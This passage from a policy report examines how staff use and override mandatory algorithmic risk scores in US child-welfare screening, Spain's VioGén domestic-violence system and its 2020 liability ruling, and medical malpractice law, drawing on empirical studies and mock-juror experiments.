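The label may have had little to do with it, however. Because of a software fault, some referrals that should have had the label appeared without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in a 2022 follow-up that staff investigated these referrals just as often as the labeled ones, though most of them still displayed fairly high scores. The tool's arrival may also have made staff pay more attention to family history. The county changed other rules at about the same time, including which families automatically got a home visit, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that the tool caused the whole increase.

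The evidence on the later version has the same difficulty. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared the 17 months from late October 2019 with a period before the county had any tool. The chance of an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase among families under the high-risk protocol. They could not separate the tool's effect from the effects of COVID-19 and the policy changes around the tool. The county's 2024 summary gives no override rate for the later version, but it describes supervisors as overriding both defaults "regularly".

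When the hotline was short of staff, screeners put off their duty to consult the score and relied on their own judgment. In late 2017, overwhelmed by calls, they began using what callers had told them to sort the calls into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious before running the score. Some calls in the last group were found a week or two later to have high scores. The county had no monitoring to catch this, and admits it was lucky to notice. Judge Brown in Esthappan's study responded to time pressure in the opposite way, turning to the score when he had no time to read the file.

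### What staff did with miscalculated scores

The fault that removed some labels also produced scores that were wrong by the model's own standard, which allows a rare test of whether people override a wrong score. Some live database queries returned zero when the records held something else, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The county's list of technical lessons describes an error that would have this effect. Programmers had pointed some variables to the tables for finished records, but during a call the data was still in temporary tables. Less serious errors arose when people's roles changed as a case developed, for instance when a different adult became the alleged perpetrator.

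The county disclosed the fault, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call uncommon. Most displayed scores matched the recalculated ones or came close, and about 10% were off by more than five points. The analysis covered 11,802 referrals between August 2016 and December 2017. It left out reports that the law required staff to investigate and families already under investigation, because staff had no choice in those cases.

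De-Arteaga and colleagues found that among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. The two rates would have been equal if staff had simply followed the display. Investigators, who saw no score, then accepted more than half of the first group for services and 15% of the second. Staff investigated families who should have had the "mandatory" label about as often as if it had appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

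Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. Over most of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families whose scores were correct. A difference appeared only at the top, where they investigated 66% of all families with the label and 57% of those who had it by mistake. The 57% figure is uncertain because the follow-up counted only 41 mistaken labels. From chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 72%.

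The follow-up also compared these 41 families with unlabeled families whose correct scores were similar. Staff investigated the mislabeled families more often, and those they investigated were less likely to need services. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a hint of automation bias, though neither result met their standard for statistical significance. Both comparisons can be right, since staff may have resisted mistaken labels more than correct ones and still investigated some families only because of the label.

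Despite this weakness, the study is the best field evidence that human oversight of a compulsory score can work. The staff were professionals deciding about real families, and they did not know which scores were wrong. The researchers could identify the wrong scores without waiting for an outcome, and the investigators' findings provided a check independent of the score. None of the bail or sentencing studies could test as directly whether people depart from a mistaken score.

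The main limit is that the fault did not affect families at random. It tended to erase a family's history, so the families whose scores were too low were those with a history to erase, and they may have been in more danger than others with the same correct score. The follow-up supports this. Among families with the same correct score, those whose displayed score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated, and their investigations had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. Staff were clearly responding to real danger, but we can't tell from these figures how often they would catch an error affecting an ordinary family.

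Staff could correct for a wrong score without noticing the error, because they could form their own view from the call and the original records, which were still accurate. In a county survey, more than 60% of respondents said they rarely or never searched further when a score was high, often because they had already been through the records. The display showed only the score, not its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if they had seen the zeros in the inputs, but that they might also have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped reading the files.

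The decisions of Allegheny's staff moved closer to the score after its launch, so they were using it, unlike the Pennsylvania judges who never found the box on the sentencing form. But the staff also had other information to weigh against the score.

### Staff who learned the job without the score

Many of these screeners had worked at the hotline before the tool existed and knew how to interpret raw records. In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired later would do as well, and their follow-up repeats the question without testing it. The follow-up does report that staff who had handled at least 500 referrals both before and after the launch also made decisions more closely aligned with the score once the tool was in use, so experience did not prevent the tool from influencing them. It remains unknown whether experience is what allowed screeners to correct the tool.

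The question is more pressing now that the tool is ten years old and many current screeners have presumably never worked without it. In 2024 the county was planning to add a training module for new staff on the science behind the tool and to give individual feedback on overrides that improved or weakened decisions. Having screeners practice judging cases with the score hidden would address the question more directly.

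### Race and the score

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) examined whether the tool changed the gaps between Black and white children in investigation and removal rates. They compared the gaps before and after the launch, using referrals that the tool did not cover as a control group. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, they found that the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Among families the county investigated, the gap in removal rates fell from 4.3 points to 1.2. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had helped to design the tool, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation.

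The evidence only partly confirms this. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that racial gaps generally narrowed under the second version, although some of the longer-term ones widened. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no narrowing in the first 17 months. Before the launch, staff investigated 68% of referrals involving Black children and 59% of others. Afterward, they investigated 62% and 53%, so the gap remained 9 points. The later studies cover a model that no longer predicted repeat reports, which may explain some of the difference. The county's first evaluation also found that the gap in case openings closed partly because staff opened more cases for white children, which families who would rather avoid the agency may not see as an improvement.

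A finding in the follow-up by De-Arteaga and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. If the county had investigated strictly in order of the displayed scores, at the same overall rate, it would have investigated 66% of referrals involving Black children and 51% of other referrals. The gap would have been 15 percentage points instead of 9, so human discretion reduced the disparity that the scores alone would have produced.

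Rittenhouse and colleagues compared Black and white children with similar scores. Using the score more consistently leads to more equal treatment of these children. The 15-point gap, however, arises because Black children have higher scores on average. By the end of 2017, 47% of Black children had a score between 15 and 20, compared with 39% of white children, partly because the records reflect earlier decisions by the police and other agencies. A county could therefore treat children with the same score alike and still investigate Black families much more often.

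Some staff seem to have been aware of this. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues interviewed caseworkers for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). Haim and Vaithianathan's *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026) cites that study as evidence that staff may deliberately soften a tool's recommendations.

### Fear of defying the score

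The 39% override rate does not measure how screeners feel when they override the tool. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed the county's call screeners. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary of the findings, some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback. They did not know which data the model used or how it weighted them, so some reran it with slightly altered details to see what would happen, and one asked a researcher to explain it. They decided whether to trust a score by piecing together from the allegations what was going on in the family.

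The county had already responded in 2019 to the worry that caseworkers would be afraid to "defy the score". It said that only supervisors make the final decision, and that they have full discretion whatever the score. As evidence, it said staff had investigated just 63% of the "mandatory" referrals in the first year, and about 30% of the referrals with the lowest scores.

These figures show that overriding was possible and common. They are weaker evidence about fear, because an office that overrides 37% of labels might override 50% if nobody reviewed the reasons. The answer also concerns supervisors, whereas Kawakami and colleagues interviewed the screeners who make recommendations to them. According to the same document, the county was considering a "stronger approach" to get more agreement on very high and very low scores. Staff who knew this could reasonably conclude that management saw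 many of their overrides as a problem.

Fear of blame pushes staff toward investigating, as the high-risk default does. Haim and Vaithianathan point out that an agency can expect bad publicity and political pressure if it dismisses a report and the child dies. A needless investigation burdens and stigmatizes a family but rarely makes the news. The law shields caseworkers from many lawsuits, as the section on malpractice discusses, but not from that publicity. A supervisor who overrides a high score also leaves a written explanation that others can read after a tragedy. The low-risk protocol is closer to Kentucky's bail law, because it gives staff official support for the decision they could later regret. If blame matters as much as Albright's model implies, that protocol should change more decisions than the high-risk one, but the county has published no comparison of the two.

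### A score that teams only look at

Douglas County's tool closely resembles the second version of Allegheny's. It uses LASSO on 460 variables from child welfare and public benefit records to score a child's risk of removal from home within two years on a scale of 1 to 20. Children scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those scoring 20 had a 35% chance.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of the meetings where teams decided which reports to investigate. As part of a randomized trial, the county gave the score to some teams but not others. The researchers obtained usable recordings of 41 meetings, covering 207 referrals. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral. They went through the family's past contact with the authorities, read the new report,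 discussed it and reached a view before those with access opened the score.

Teams never questioned a score that agreed with their view. They noted the agreement and moved on. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated them, because they had to choose between investigating and doing nothing. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and another called such scores "useless". The screen also showed the percentage chance of removal, which might have helped, but nobody discussed it.

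Teams paid the most attention to a score when it was extreme and contradicted their view, but they usually responded with reasons why it was wrong. Caseworkers argued that the model gave too much weight to old events or to alcohol, or that it left out the current report. Some of these objections were sound, since the model did exclude the current allegation and so could not account for a new injury or a recent divorce. Others were guesses by staff who had little technical training, several of whom admitted they had not read the material. In one case, a team dismissed a report despite a score of 19 because the family's problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them.

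Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a high score changed. In one, a team had decided to dismiss an ambiguous report of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had planned no further action on a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After a score of 20 made one member uncomfortable, the team alerted the colleagues handling that case.

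Across the referrals, the score and the decision were not significantly related. With so few cases, this rules out a strong tendency to investigate higher-scoring families but not a modest one. Within the researchers' margin of error, a family scoring ten points higher than another could have had anywhere from about a third of the other's odds of being investigated to nearly double. The teams also knew they were being filmed, and the recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced.

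The order of the meeting probably mattered. Teams committed to a view before they saw the score, so it could not influence how they read the report. This protected against deference, but it also gave them a view to defend. Either way, they kept the final decision in practice as well as formally, though few of them used the score to check their own reasoning.

Results from the full Douglas trial, which Eiermann and colleagues cite, suggest that caseworkers with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, possibly because they feared missing a child in danger. In another large western county where staff only saw the score, Haim and Vaithianathan found modest effects that mostly concerned low-risk families and faded over time. That study's design is weak because, for the period before the tool arrived, the researchers could not reliably tell morning meetings,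 which later had the score, from afternoon meetings.

Haim and Vaithianathan argue from such results that a score staff may ignore tends to become superfluous, so an agency that wants it to matter has to enforce it with a rule. They suggest presuming that high-risk referrals need an investigation unless the team overrides the presumption and gives reasons. Allegheny has had almost the same rule since 2016, and concluded in its own assessment that the rule increased agreement very little.

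### Fewer injuries without more agreement

A score can still have large effects when staff only see it. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo report a randomized evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors received the usual case records for every child, but a score for only some. Access to the score led to more services and foster care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and they found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

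In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a trial in Larimer County, Colorado, with a sample of 4,681, that randomized whether workers allocating investigations had access to a tool of this kind. Access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29% and also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. The main analysis left out hospital visits in the first 30 days after a report, when an investigation might still be under way. Grimon and Mills also checked the estimate with a 60-day gap and with every visit included.

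An early summary of the trial suggests that workers did not prevent these injuries by following the score. Workers without the tool, the control group, investigated high-risk families more often than low-risk ones. Workers with the tool were less likely than the control group to investigate families it rated high risk, and more likely to investigate those it rated low risk.

This makes sense if the score changed what workers looked at. The score summarizes a family's past, so a worker who has it can spend more effort on the current report, which describes what is happening now. Grimon and Mills found that workers with access to the score did examine this complementary information more closely.

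An invented example shows how outcomes can improve while agreement with the score falls. A team receives 100 referrals, half with high scores and half with low ones, and can investigate 40. Ten of the children are in serious danger, six with high scores and four with low. Without the tool, the team relies mostly on family history and investigates 30 high-scoring families and 10 low-scoring ones. If its choices within each half are no better than random, it finds about four of the ten children. With the tool, it reads the reports more carefully and investigates 25 high-scoring families and 15 low-scoring ones. It now finds eight of the ten children, five with high scores and three with low. But its decisions match a rule of investigating high scores and dismissing low ones in only 60% of cases, down from 70%.

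An agency that judged this team by how often it agreed with the score would conclude that the tool had failed, and might respond by making the score the default. That could undo the benefit, because a team that has to justify departing from the score has less reason to look for what the score leaves out.

The effect on injuries is more certain than this explanation of it, because Grimon and Mills randomized access to the score but not how closely workers read reports. The simplest version of the explanation is that the score saves time, which workers then spend on the report. Evidence from Douglas County gives this little support. Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites an estimate from the trial there that the tool cut the time per referral by about 5%, or 36 seconds of a 12-minute discussion.

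## VioGén: the score Spanish police must compute for domestic violence victims

Spanish police must obtain a risk score before they decide how to protect a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner. They may override the score only upward, whereas supervisors in Allegheny County, who must also obtain a score, may override theirs in either direction. VioGén, the system that produces the Spanish score, began operating in July 2007, and police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 they had made more than 7.1 million assessments with it, covering over 831,500 women.

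### From the woman's report to her protection

Spain's 2004 law on gender violence requires the police to take account of an official protocol for protecting victims, but the rules about the score come from the Interior Ministry. Its Secretary of State for Security issued the first set in Instruction 10/2007 and later versions in Instructions 7/2016 and 4/2019. The current version, Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect on June 30, 2025. It requires officers to use the ministry's standard forms to assess the risk in every case of gender violence.

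An officer first checks whether the woman or the man is already in VioGén. The officer then gathers information from both of them, witnesses, relatives and documents, and fills in a form called the VPR (police risk assessment). The woman never fills it in herself. In 2022 the form had 35 yes-or-no questions on matters such as weapons, money problems and controlling behavior, according to a New York Times investigation that The Star republished in 2024. VioGén then assigns a level, which until 2025 was negligible ("no apreciado", roughly "none detected"), low, medium, high or extreme. Officers must finish the assessment before the woman leaves the station, even if she makes no formal complaint. They may redo the form for up to 72 hours as they learn more, and the final result goes to the judge and the prosecutor.

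Each level carries protection measures that the police must apply at once. Officers may add others. If they lack the staff to carry out the measures, they must tell their superiors and record the problem in VioGén. Women at the lower levels mostly get follow-up calls, while those at higher levels can get patrols and monitoring of the man's movements, with 24-hour surveillance in extreme cases.

The risk level also sets how soon the police must reassess the woman, using a second form called the VPER. Molina Sánchez (2026), in *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa*, gives the deadlines under the 2019 rules. The 2025 instruction changed these deadlines only at the bottom of the scale.

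| Level | Next assessment under the 2019 rules | Next assessment since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 90 days | Level abolished |
| Low | 60 days | 60 days with a court order in force, 90 days without |
| Medium | 30 days | 30 days |
| High | 7 days | 7 days |
| Extreme | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The score is a weighted questionnaire. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez (2023) point out in *Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de la violencia contra las mujeres* that the ministry has published the questions but not the weights. The 2025 instruction states that VioGén includes no machine learning and that its cutoffs do not change as police use it, although some Spanish writers have described the system as artificial intelligence.

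### Officers may raise the level but not lower it

VioGén prompts the officer to agree or disagree with the risk level it returns. Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, explains that under the 2019 instruction an officer who disagreed had to reject the result and assign a higher level. Instruction 7/2016 also allowed only increases, and García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez add that an officer who raised the level had to include a short explanation.

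The 2025 instruction keeps the restriction. Officers may raise the level, at the first assessment or a later one, if they think the woman needs better protection and have seen signs of danger that the form's indicators do not reflect. Read strictly, the second condition prevents an officer from raising the level just because they think VioGén gives extreme jealousy too little weight, since the form already asks about it.

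Officially, VioGén is only an aid. Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), the ministry's manual for officers, describes the assessment as a probabilistic estimate meant to help a professional decide. The 2025 instruction says that the officer makes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement", but adds that the officer must follow the protocol's rules, and those rules allow only one kind of disagreement. Every arrangement in the opening section's list of duties left the human the last word. VioGén leaves it to an officer who thinks the level is too low, but not to one who thinks it is too high. (A later section tests the system against Article 14 of the EU AI Act.)

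The restriction is easy to justify because a woman can be killed if her level is too low. But a level that is too high takes officers away from other women. A Civil Guard commander in Seville told the Times that about 20 new cases arrive there every day, and a police union said that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. This workload also makes it harder for officers to override the score, because raising a case from medium to high commits the police to a new assessment every week instead of every month, along with all the measures for the higher level.

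An officer could still lower the result indirectly by changing the answers. Several questions call for judgment, and the officer may redo the form before it goes to court. Riley found pretrial officers in Virginia doing this with their checklist. There is no comparable evidence about Spanish police, but records of the risk levels officers accepted would not show whether they had changed answers to get them.

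### Where the 95% figure comes from

The Star reports that officers accept VioGén's level about 95% of the time, attributing the figure to unnamed "officials". The figure is often quoted as proof that officers defer to VioGén, but The Star doesn't give the year or the number of cases, or say whether follow-up assessments are included. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez also write that officers usually leave the level unchanged, and that VioGén therefore works in practice as a fully automated system. They cite a 2018 report by Spanish campaign groups to the Council of Europe, but give no percentage.

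Like other agreement rates, the figure is hard to interpret even if it is exactly right, because nobody knows what levels officers would have chosen without VioGén. The ban on lowering the level also hides some disagreement. Suppose officers assess 100 women and, on their own judgment, would choose a higher level than VioGén's for 10, a lower one for 20 and the same one for 70. They can't lower the level for the 20. If they raise it for five of the 10, the ministry will record 95% agreement, although the officers disagreed with VioGén about 30 women. They accepted VioGén's level for 25 of those women, in 20 cases because the rules required it.

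The figure shows that officers sometimes override the score. If it held for all 7.1 million assessments, they would have raised the risk level about 356,000 times. The ministry has published nothing that would show whether they raised it for the right women.

Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, told the Times that people should state their own decision before seeing the machine's. The teams in Douglas County did this. In Spain, an officer could record a risk level before VioGén displayed its own, which would take one extra click and supply the missing baseline.

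### How accurate the levels are

The ministry has not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works, and only a few figures are public. About 8% of the women it rated negligible risk and 14% of those it rated low risk have reported further harm. The ratings put these two groups in the right order, but some women in the negligible group, whose risk level is called "none detected", still reported more violence, and the true share must be higher than 8% because some women don't report it.

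These rates alone don't show how well VioGén separates safe women from endangered ones. That would also require the rates at the higher risk levels, and even those would be hard to interpret. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez observe that if VioGén rates a woman's risk as extreme and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong, or the police protection it triggered may have worked.

Comparing women just below and just above the cutoff for medium risk, much as Albright did with defendants in Kentucky, could help to separate the two, because the police protect women above the cutoff more closely. Only the ministry has the underlying points needed for this comparison.

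The ministry has refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit, so outsiders have had to work without the weights. In 2022 the Spanish foundation Eticas published what it called an external audit. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez cite it and a report by the Council of Europe's experts on violence against women for the criticism that VioGén still fails to detect high risk in many women who report violence and are later killed. Without the weights, nobody outside the ministry can tell whether the formula or the officer's answers caused a particular failure.

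Bad answers may explain many failures. A woman from a village in southern Spain, whom the Times calls Luz, repeatedly got a low rating because she was afraid and ashamed to tell the whole story to police officers, some of whom she knew. An officer who checked only the arithmetic would not have found this mistake. After she began working with a specialist lawyer, her risk level rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

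### What 98 killings can and can't show

The best-known evidence against VioGén concerns the 990 women killed by their partners or former partners between 2007 and 2024. The police had assessed 247 of them with VioGén. The ministry declined to disclose the risk levels of those 247, so the Times took the levels of 98 from reports by a Spanish judicial agency. Of those 98 women, 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk.

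This sounds as though VioGén does worse than a coin toss, but the number means little without knowing how many women are at each level. In 2024, 83% of the 92,000 women with active cases were at the lower levels. If the levels had nothing to do with the danger of being killed, about 81 of the 98 women should have come from that group. Only 55 did. The other 43 came from the 17% of women at medium risk or above, which makes the rate of killing there nearly four times as high:

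(43 / 17) / (55 / 83) ≈ 3.8.

The estimate is rough because the killings happened over more than a decade, while the shares come from a single year. The police were also protecting the women at the higher levels, so the underlying difference in danger may be greater.

No tool could do very well at predicting which women will be killed. According to the ministry, partners have killed about 0.03% of the women in the system, or 30 in every 100,000. Suppose VioGén rated 17,000 of those 100,000 women medium risk or above, and that this group included all 30 victims. Fewer than one in 500 women in the group would have been killed, and the police could not have told from that rating which ones.

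In its defense, the ministry said that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. VioGén's designers built it to predict any new violence. They added a separate scale for lethal violence only in 2019, after finding that killings have different warning signs from less serious attacks.

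The ministry's positive claim, that VioGén has helped to reduce violence against women, is weaker. The ministry called this an "incontestable fact", and government figures show that repeat attacks fell from 40% of cases to about 15% after 2007. VioGén may well have contributed. But the comparison spans 17 years, so it also reflects every other change in Spanish policing, courts and support for victims. If more women with less serious cases came forward, the rate would have fallen even without VioGén.

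### The judgment of 30 September 2020

Early on September 17, 2016, Stefany González Escarramán, who was 26, went to the Civil Guard post in Sanlúcar la Mayor, near Seville, with a medical report of her injuries. She had scratches on her neck and chest, a bruise under her left eye and a swollen cheek. She said her husband had punched her, thrown an object that hit their three-year-old son, and forced her to have sex. She asked for a protection order, and the officers recorded her risk as "no apreciado".

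The local court refused the order. The judge noted that the husband and wife had accused each other of assault, that the husband had no criminal record, and that the officers had rated the risk "no apreciado". The prosecutor had also recommended refusal, and nobody appealed.

Five days later, she was talking to staff at the municipal equality office in Olivares, which helps women in her position, when her husband walked in without permission. The staff recorded that she shook, wept, wet herself and could hardly speak. She had told them that he had once tried to stab her, and had tried to kill his first wife with his service weapon while a policeman in the Dominican Republic. The Civil Guard was in contact with the office but did not reassess her risk. On October 16 he stabbed her to death in the street in front of their children. He killed himself in 2020 while serving a 28-year sentence,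 according to The Local's *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family* (2020).

The Interior Ministry rejected her family's claim for compensation. A majority of the Council of State, which advises the government, agreed, reasoning that the police assessment had not caused her death and that any complaint should be about the judge's error. The council's president and three other members dissented. On September 30, 2020, the Audiencia Nacional, a national court that hears claims against ministries, sided with the dissenters and held the ministry liable. It awarded €70,000 to each of the two children and €20,000 to each of her parents. The €180,000 total was less than half of what the family had asked for, partly because the police had caused the death only indirectly.

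### What the officers recorded and what the court faulted

Accounts of the case disagree about which risk level VioGén returned. Del Pozo Pérez (2023), in *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género*, writes that the algorithm rated the risk "low" and that the officers then recorded "no apreciado" (negligible) without further inquiry. If so, they broke the rule against lowering the level. The Star reports that VioGén itself produced the negligible rating.

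The second account is more likely. Magro Servet (2021), in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración*, reproduces long extracts from the judgment. According to these extracts, VioGén assigns a level automatically, officers may raise it, and the level in this case was "no apreciado". The extracts list many police failings but don't mention anyone lowering the level, which would have been the most obvious one. The court did call "no apreciado" the "lowest level" ("el nivel más bajo"), which a reader could easily mistake for the level named "bajo", or low. Some doubt remains because the dissenters, whom the court quotes, found no trace of the completed forms in the file.

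The court considered the initial estimate itself inadequate, because the police had not detected a risk that was there. It did not fault the officers for lowering the level or object to the police using a score. It also accepted that they had followed the protocol's formal steps and that their rating did not bind the judge. But it reasoned that protecting women requires more than collecting automated data, and that the system depends on specialized officers who can prevent violence and reassess the risk.

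The court relied on the dissenting opinion for the details, which mainly describes a failure to inquire. The officers did not look for witnesses among the neighbors, although the violence had gone on for six months. The husband's mother had seen the attack. The officers did not ask the Dominican authorities about his record, although a treaty between the two countries allowed it. They did not give proper weight to the woman's isolation, her lack of money or her fear of losing her children, and they did not use what the equality office had learned. The dissenters concluded that the risk level would have been high or extreme with this information, and they called the assessment negligent.

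Part of their argument relies on hindsight. They first said the killing alone proved the assessment wrong, but a few killings will occur even among women correctly rated low risk. The rest doesn't depend on the outcome, because her injuries, her account of forced sex and the earlier complaint about a knife, which she had withdrawn, were reasons to investigate further on the night she came in.

García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez conclude that an algorithm's rating does not relieve the police of responsibility, because the officers could and should have raised it or told the court what they knew. They also doubt that anyone can rule out a fault in the algorithm, since outsiders cannot check it. It made no difference to the family whether the algorithm or the officers were at fault, because the ministry runs VioGén and employs the officers, and so must pay in either case.

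This is the clearest ruling among the cases covered here that an authority can be liable for not looking beyond a score, but it puts limited pressure on individual officers. Spanish law can hold the state liable for harm from a public service even if nobody was negligent, so the judgment does not define how much an officer must investigate, and the ministry pays the compensation. The ruling also penalizes only risk levels that are too low, so it encourages higher levels, as does the rule that officers may only raise them.

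García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez describe the judgment as the first in Spain to hold the state liable in this field. The Council of State later accepted the state's responsibility in the case of Itziar Prats, whose former partner had killed her daughters. Proving that better policing would have saved someone remains difficult, and Molina Sánchez proposes that courts compensate families for the lost chance of survival. On a simple version of this idea,

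compensation = full damages × probability that proper protection would have prevented the harm.

If the full damages were €300,000 and proper protection would have prevented the attack in 40% of such cases, the family would receive €120,000. Molina Sánchez suggests estimating this probability from research on VioGén. That research would have to isolate the effect of protection, which the published repeat rates cannot do.

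It is unclear whether the judgment changed what officers do. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid reported that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk low, and the police accepted the rating. Her neighbors, who had heard her scream, told the Times that no officer had interviewed them. A few days later a judge granted her a restraining order despite the low rating, but her husband moved in less than 500 meters away and continued to threaten her. Her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help and was told that the police would do nothing because the score was low. Her husband killed her seven weeks after the report.

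### The 2025 protocol

Instruction 1/2025 abolished the level "no apreciado". The ministry came close to conceding its critics' point when it explained that the name did not fit the outcomes, because some women at that level were later attacked, some seriously. The lowest level is now "low", which represents the risk to the average woman who reports violence and no longer the risk in the general population.

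The name has changed, but the effect on protection is less clear. As the table of deadlines shows, the reassessment deadline at the bottom of the scale now depends on whether a court order is in force. Police must now reassess a woman formerly rated negligible within 60 days instead of 90 if she has an order, but they may wait 90 days instead of 60 to reassess a woman formerly rated low who has no order.

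Other changes affect what officers must do before they stop following a case. Under the 2016 rules, a case rated "no apreciado" without a court order had no deadline for reassessment, and the police could make it inactive. They must now contact the woman at least once, preferably in person, and reassess the risk after a court refuses an order. They must also tell her the risk level and the most important indicators behind it. She can then point out a mistake, but the instruction's rules on assessment give her no formal way to contest the result.

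No evaluation of the new protocol seems to have appeared yet. In the 2016 case, González Escarramán died 29 days after she went to the police, so the protocol's 90-day deadline would not have helped her. The requirement to reassess whenever the police learn something new that could affect the risk might have helped. Her husband's appearance at the equality office was relevant new information, but an officer would still have had to find out about it and enter it in VioGén.

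## Malpractice: how a doctor who overrides an AI is judged

When Spanish police failed to look beyond a low VioGén score, the Interior Ministry paid the compensation. In the United States, a patient can sue the individual doctor, and a jury may have to decide whether it was careless to reject an AI's advice. A radiologist must show that they acted as a careful radiologist would, whether they chose to use the AI or their hospital required it. The duty to consult still matters because it puts the advice in front of every doctor, so none of them can later say they never saw it.

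The systems in this section are mostly machine learning tools that mark suspicious scans or suggest treatments, not checklists. When doctors have to use them, the requirement usually comes from hospital policy, not statute.

### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues for malpractice must show that, more likely than not, the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and injured the patient as a result. The dispute is often about the breach. The standard of care is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done with the same resources, so a doctor can be wrong without being negligent. If many good radiologists would have missed a faint bleed on a brain scan, missing it is not a breach.

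*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in American malpractice cases, the patient and the doctor each hire their own medical experts, and a lay jury chooses between them. German judges appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case. In both countries, the test for malpractice has moved from what doctors customarily do toward what a competent doctor would do with the knowledge available, including an AI's warning.

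An AI's warning can become evidence that a doctor breached the standard of care, though it does not set that standard. Suppose a radiologist misses a faint bleed. Without an AI, the defense can call other radiologists to testify that they would have missed it too. If an AI had marked the bleed, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the mark and ask why a doctor who had been warned did not look harder. The radiologist's reading is no worse than before, but the jury now compares it with a correct answer that was on the screen. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, so the warning will still be there when the patient sues.

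### Advice right or wrong, followed or rejected

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out how existing law would treat a doctor in each situation. In their example, a doctor treating a patient with ovarian cancer consults an AI about the dose of a chemotherapy drug, and the AI may recommend the standard dose or a much higher one.

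| What happened | The AI recommended standard care | The AI recommended nonstandard care |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |
| Right advice, rejected | Injury, liability likely | Injury, liability unlikely |
| Wrong advice, followed | Injury, liability unlikely | Injury, liability likely |
| Wrong advice, rejected | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |

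On this analysis, liability depends on whether the doctor gave standard care, whatever the AI recommended. When the AI recommends standard care, the legally safe choice is therefore to follow it. If that advice turns out to be wrong and the patient is harmed, the doctor has a good defense, because other competent doctors would have given the same treatment. A doctor who harms a patient by rejecting correct advice to give standard care has no such defense. When the AI recommends something unusual, the safe choice is to reject it. Price and colleagues therefore expected doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway.

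In every row of the table, a doctor who correctly overrides the AI gains no legal benefit. The patient recovers and nobody sues, whereas a bad override may lead to a trial. The table could also change if most competent doctors come to follow a particular AI. Its advice may then become the standard of care, and rejecting even its unusual recommendations would be risky.

### What mock jurors decided

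Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this analysis on potential jurors. In March 2020 they gave each member of a nationally representative sample of American adults one of four versions of the cancer case. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams or a nonstandard dose of 4,500, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the doctor's choice harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. The results cover 1,356 people, after the researchers excluded about a third of the sample, nearly all for failing comprehension checks.

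Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American adults, and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely on medical experts. The table groups the average ratings by the treatment the doctor gave, to show how much contradicting the AI lowers a doctor's rating when the treatment is the same.

| Treatment given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors |
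|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Disagreed | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Disagreed | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

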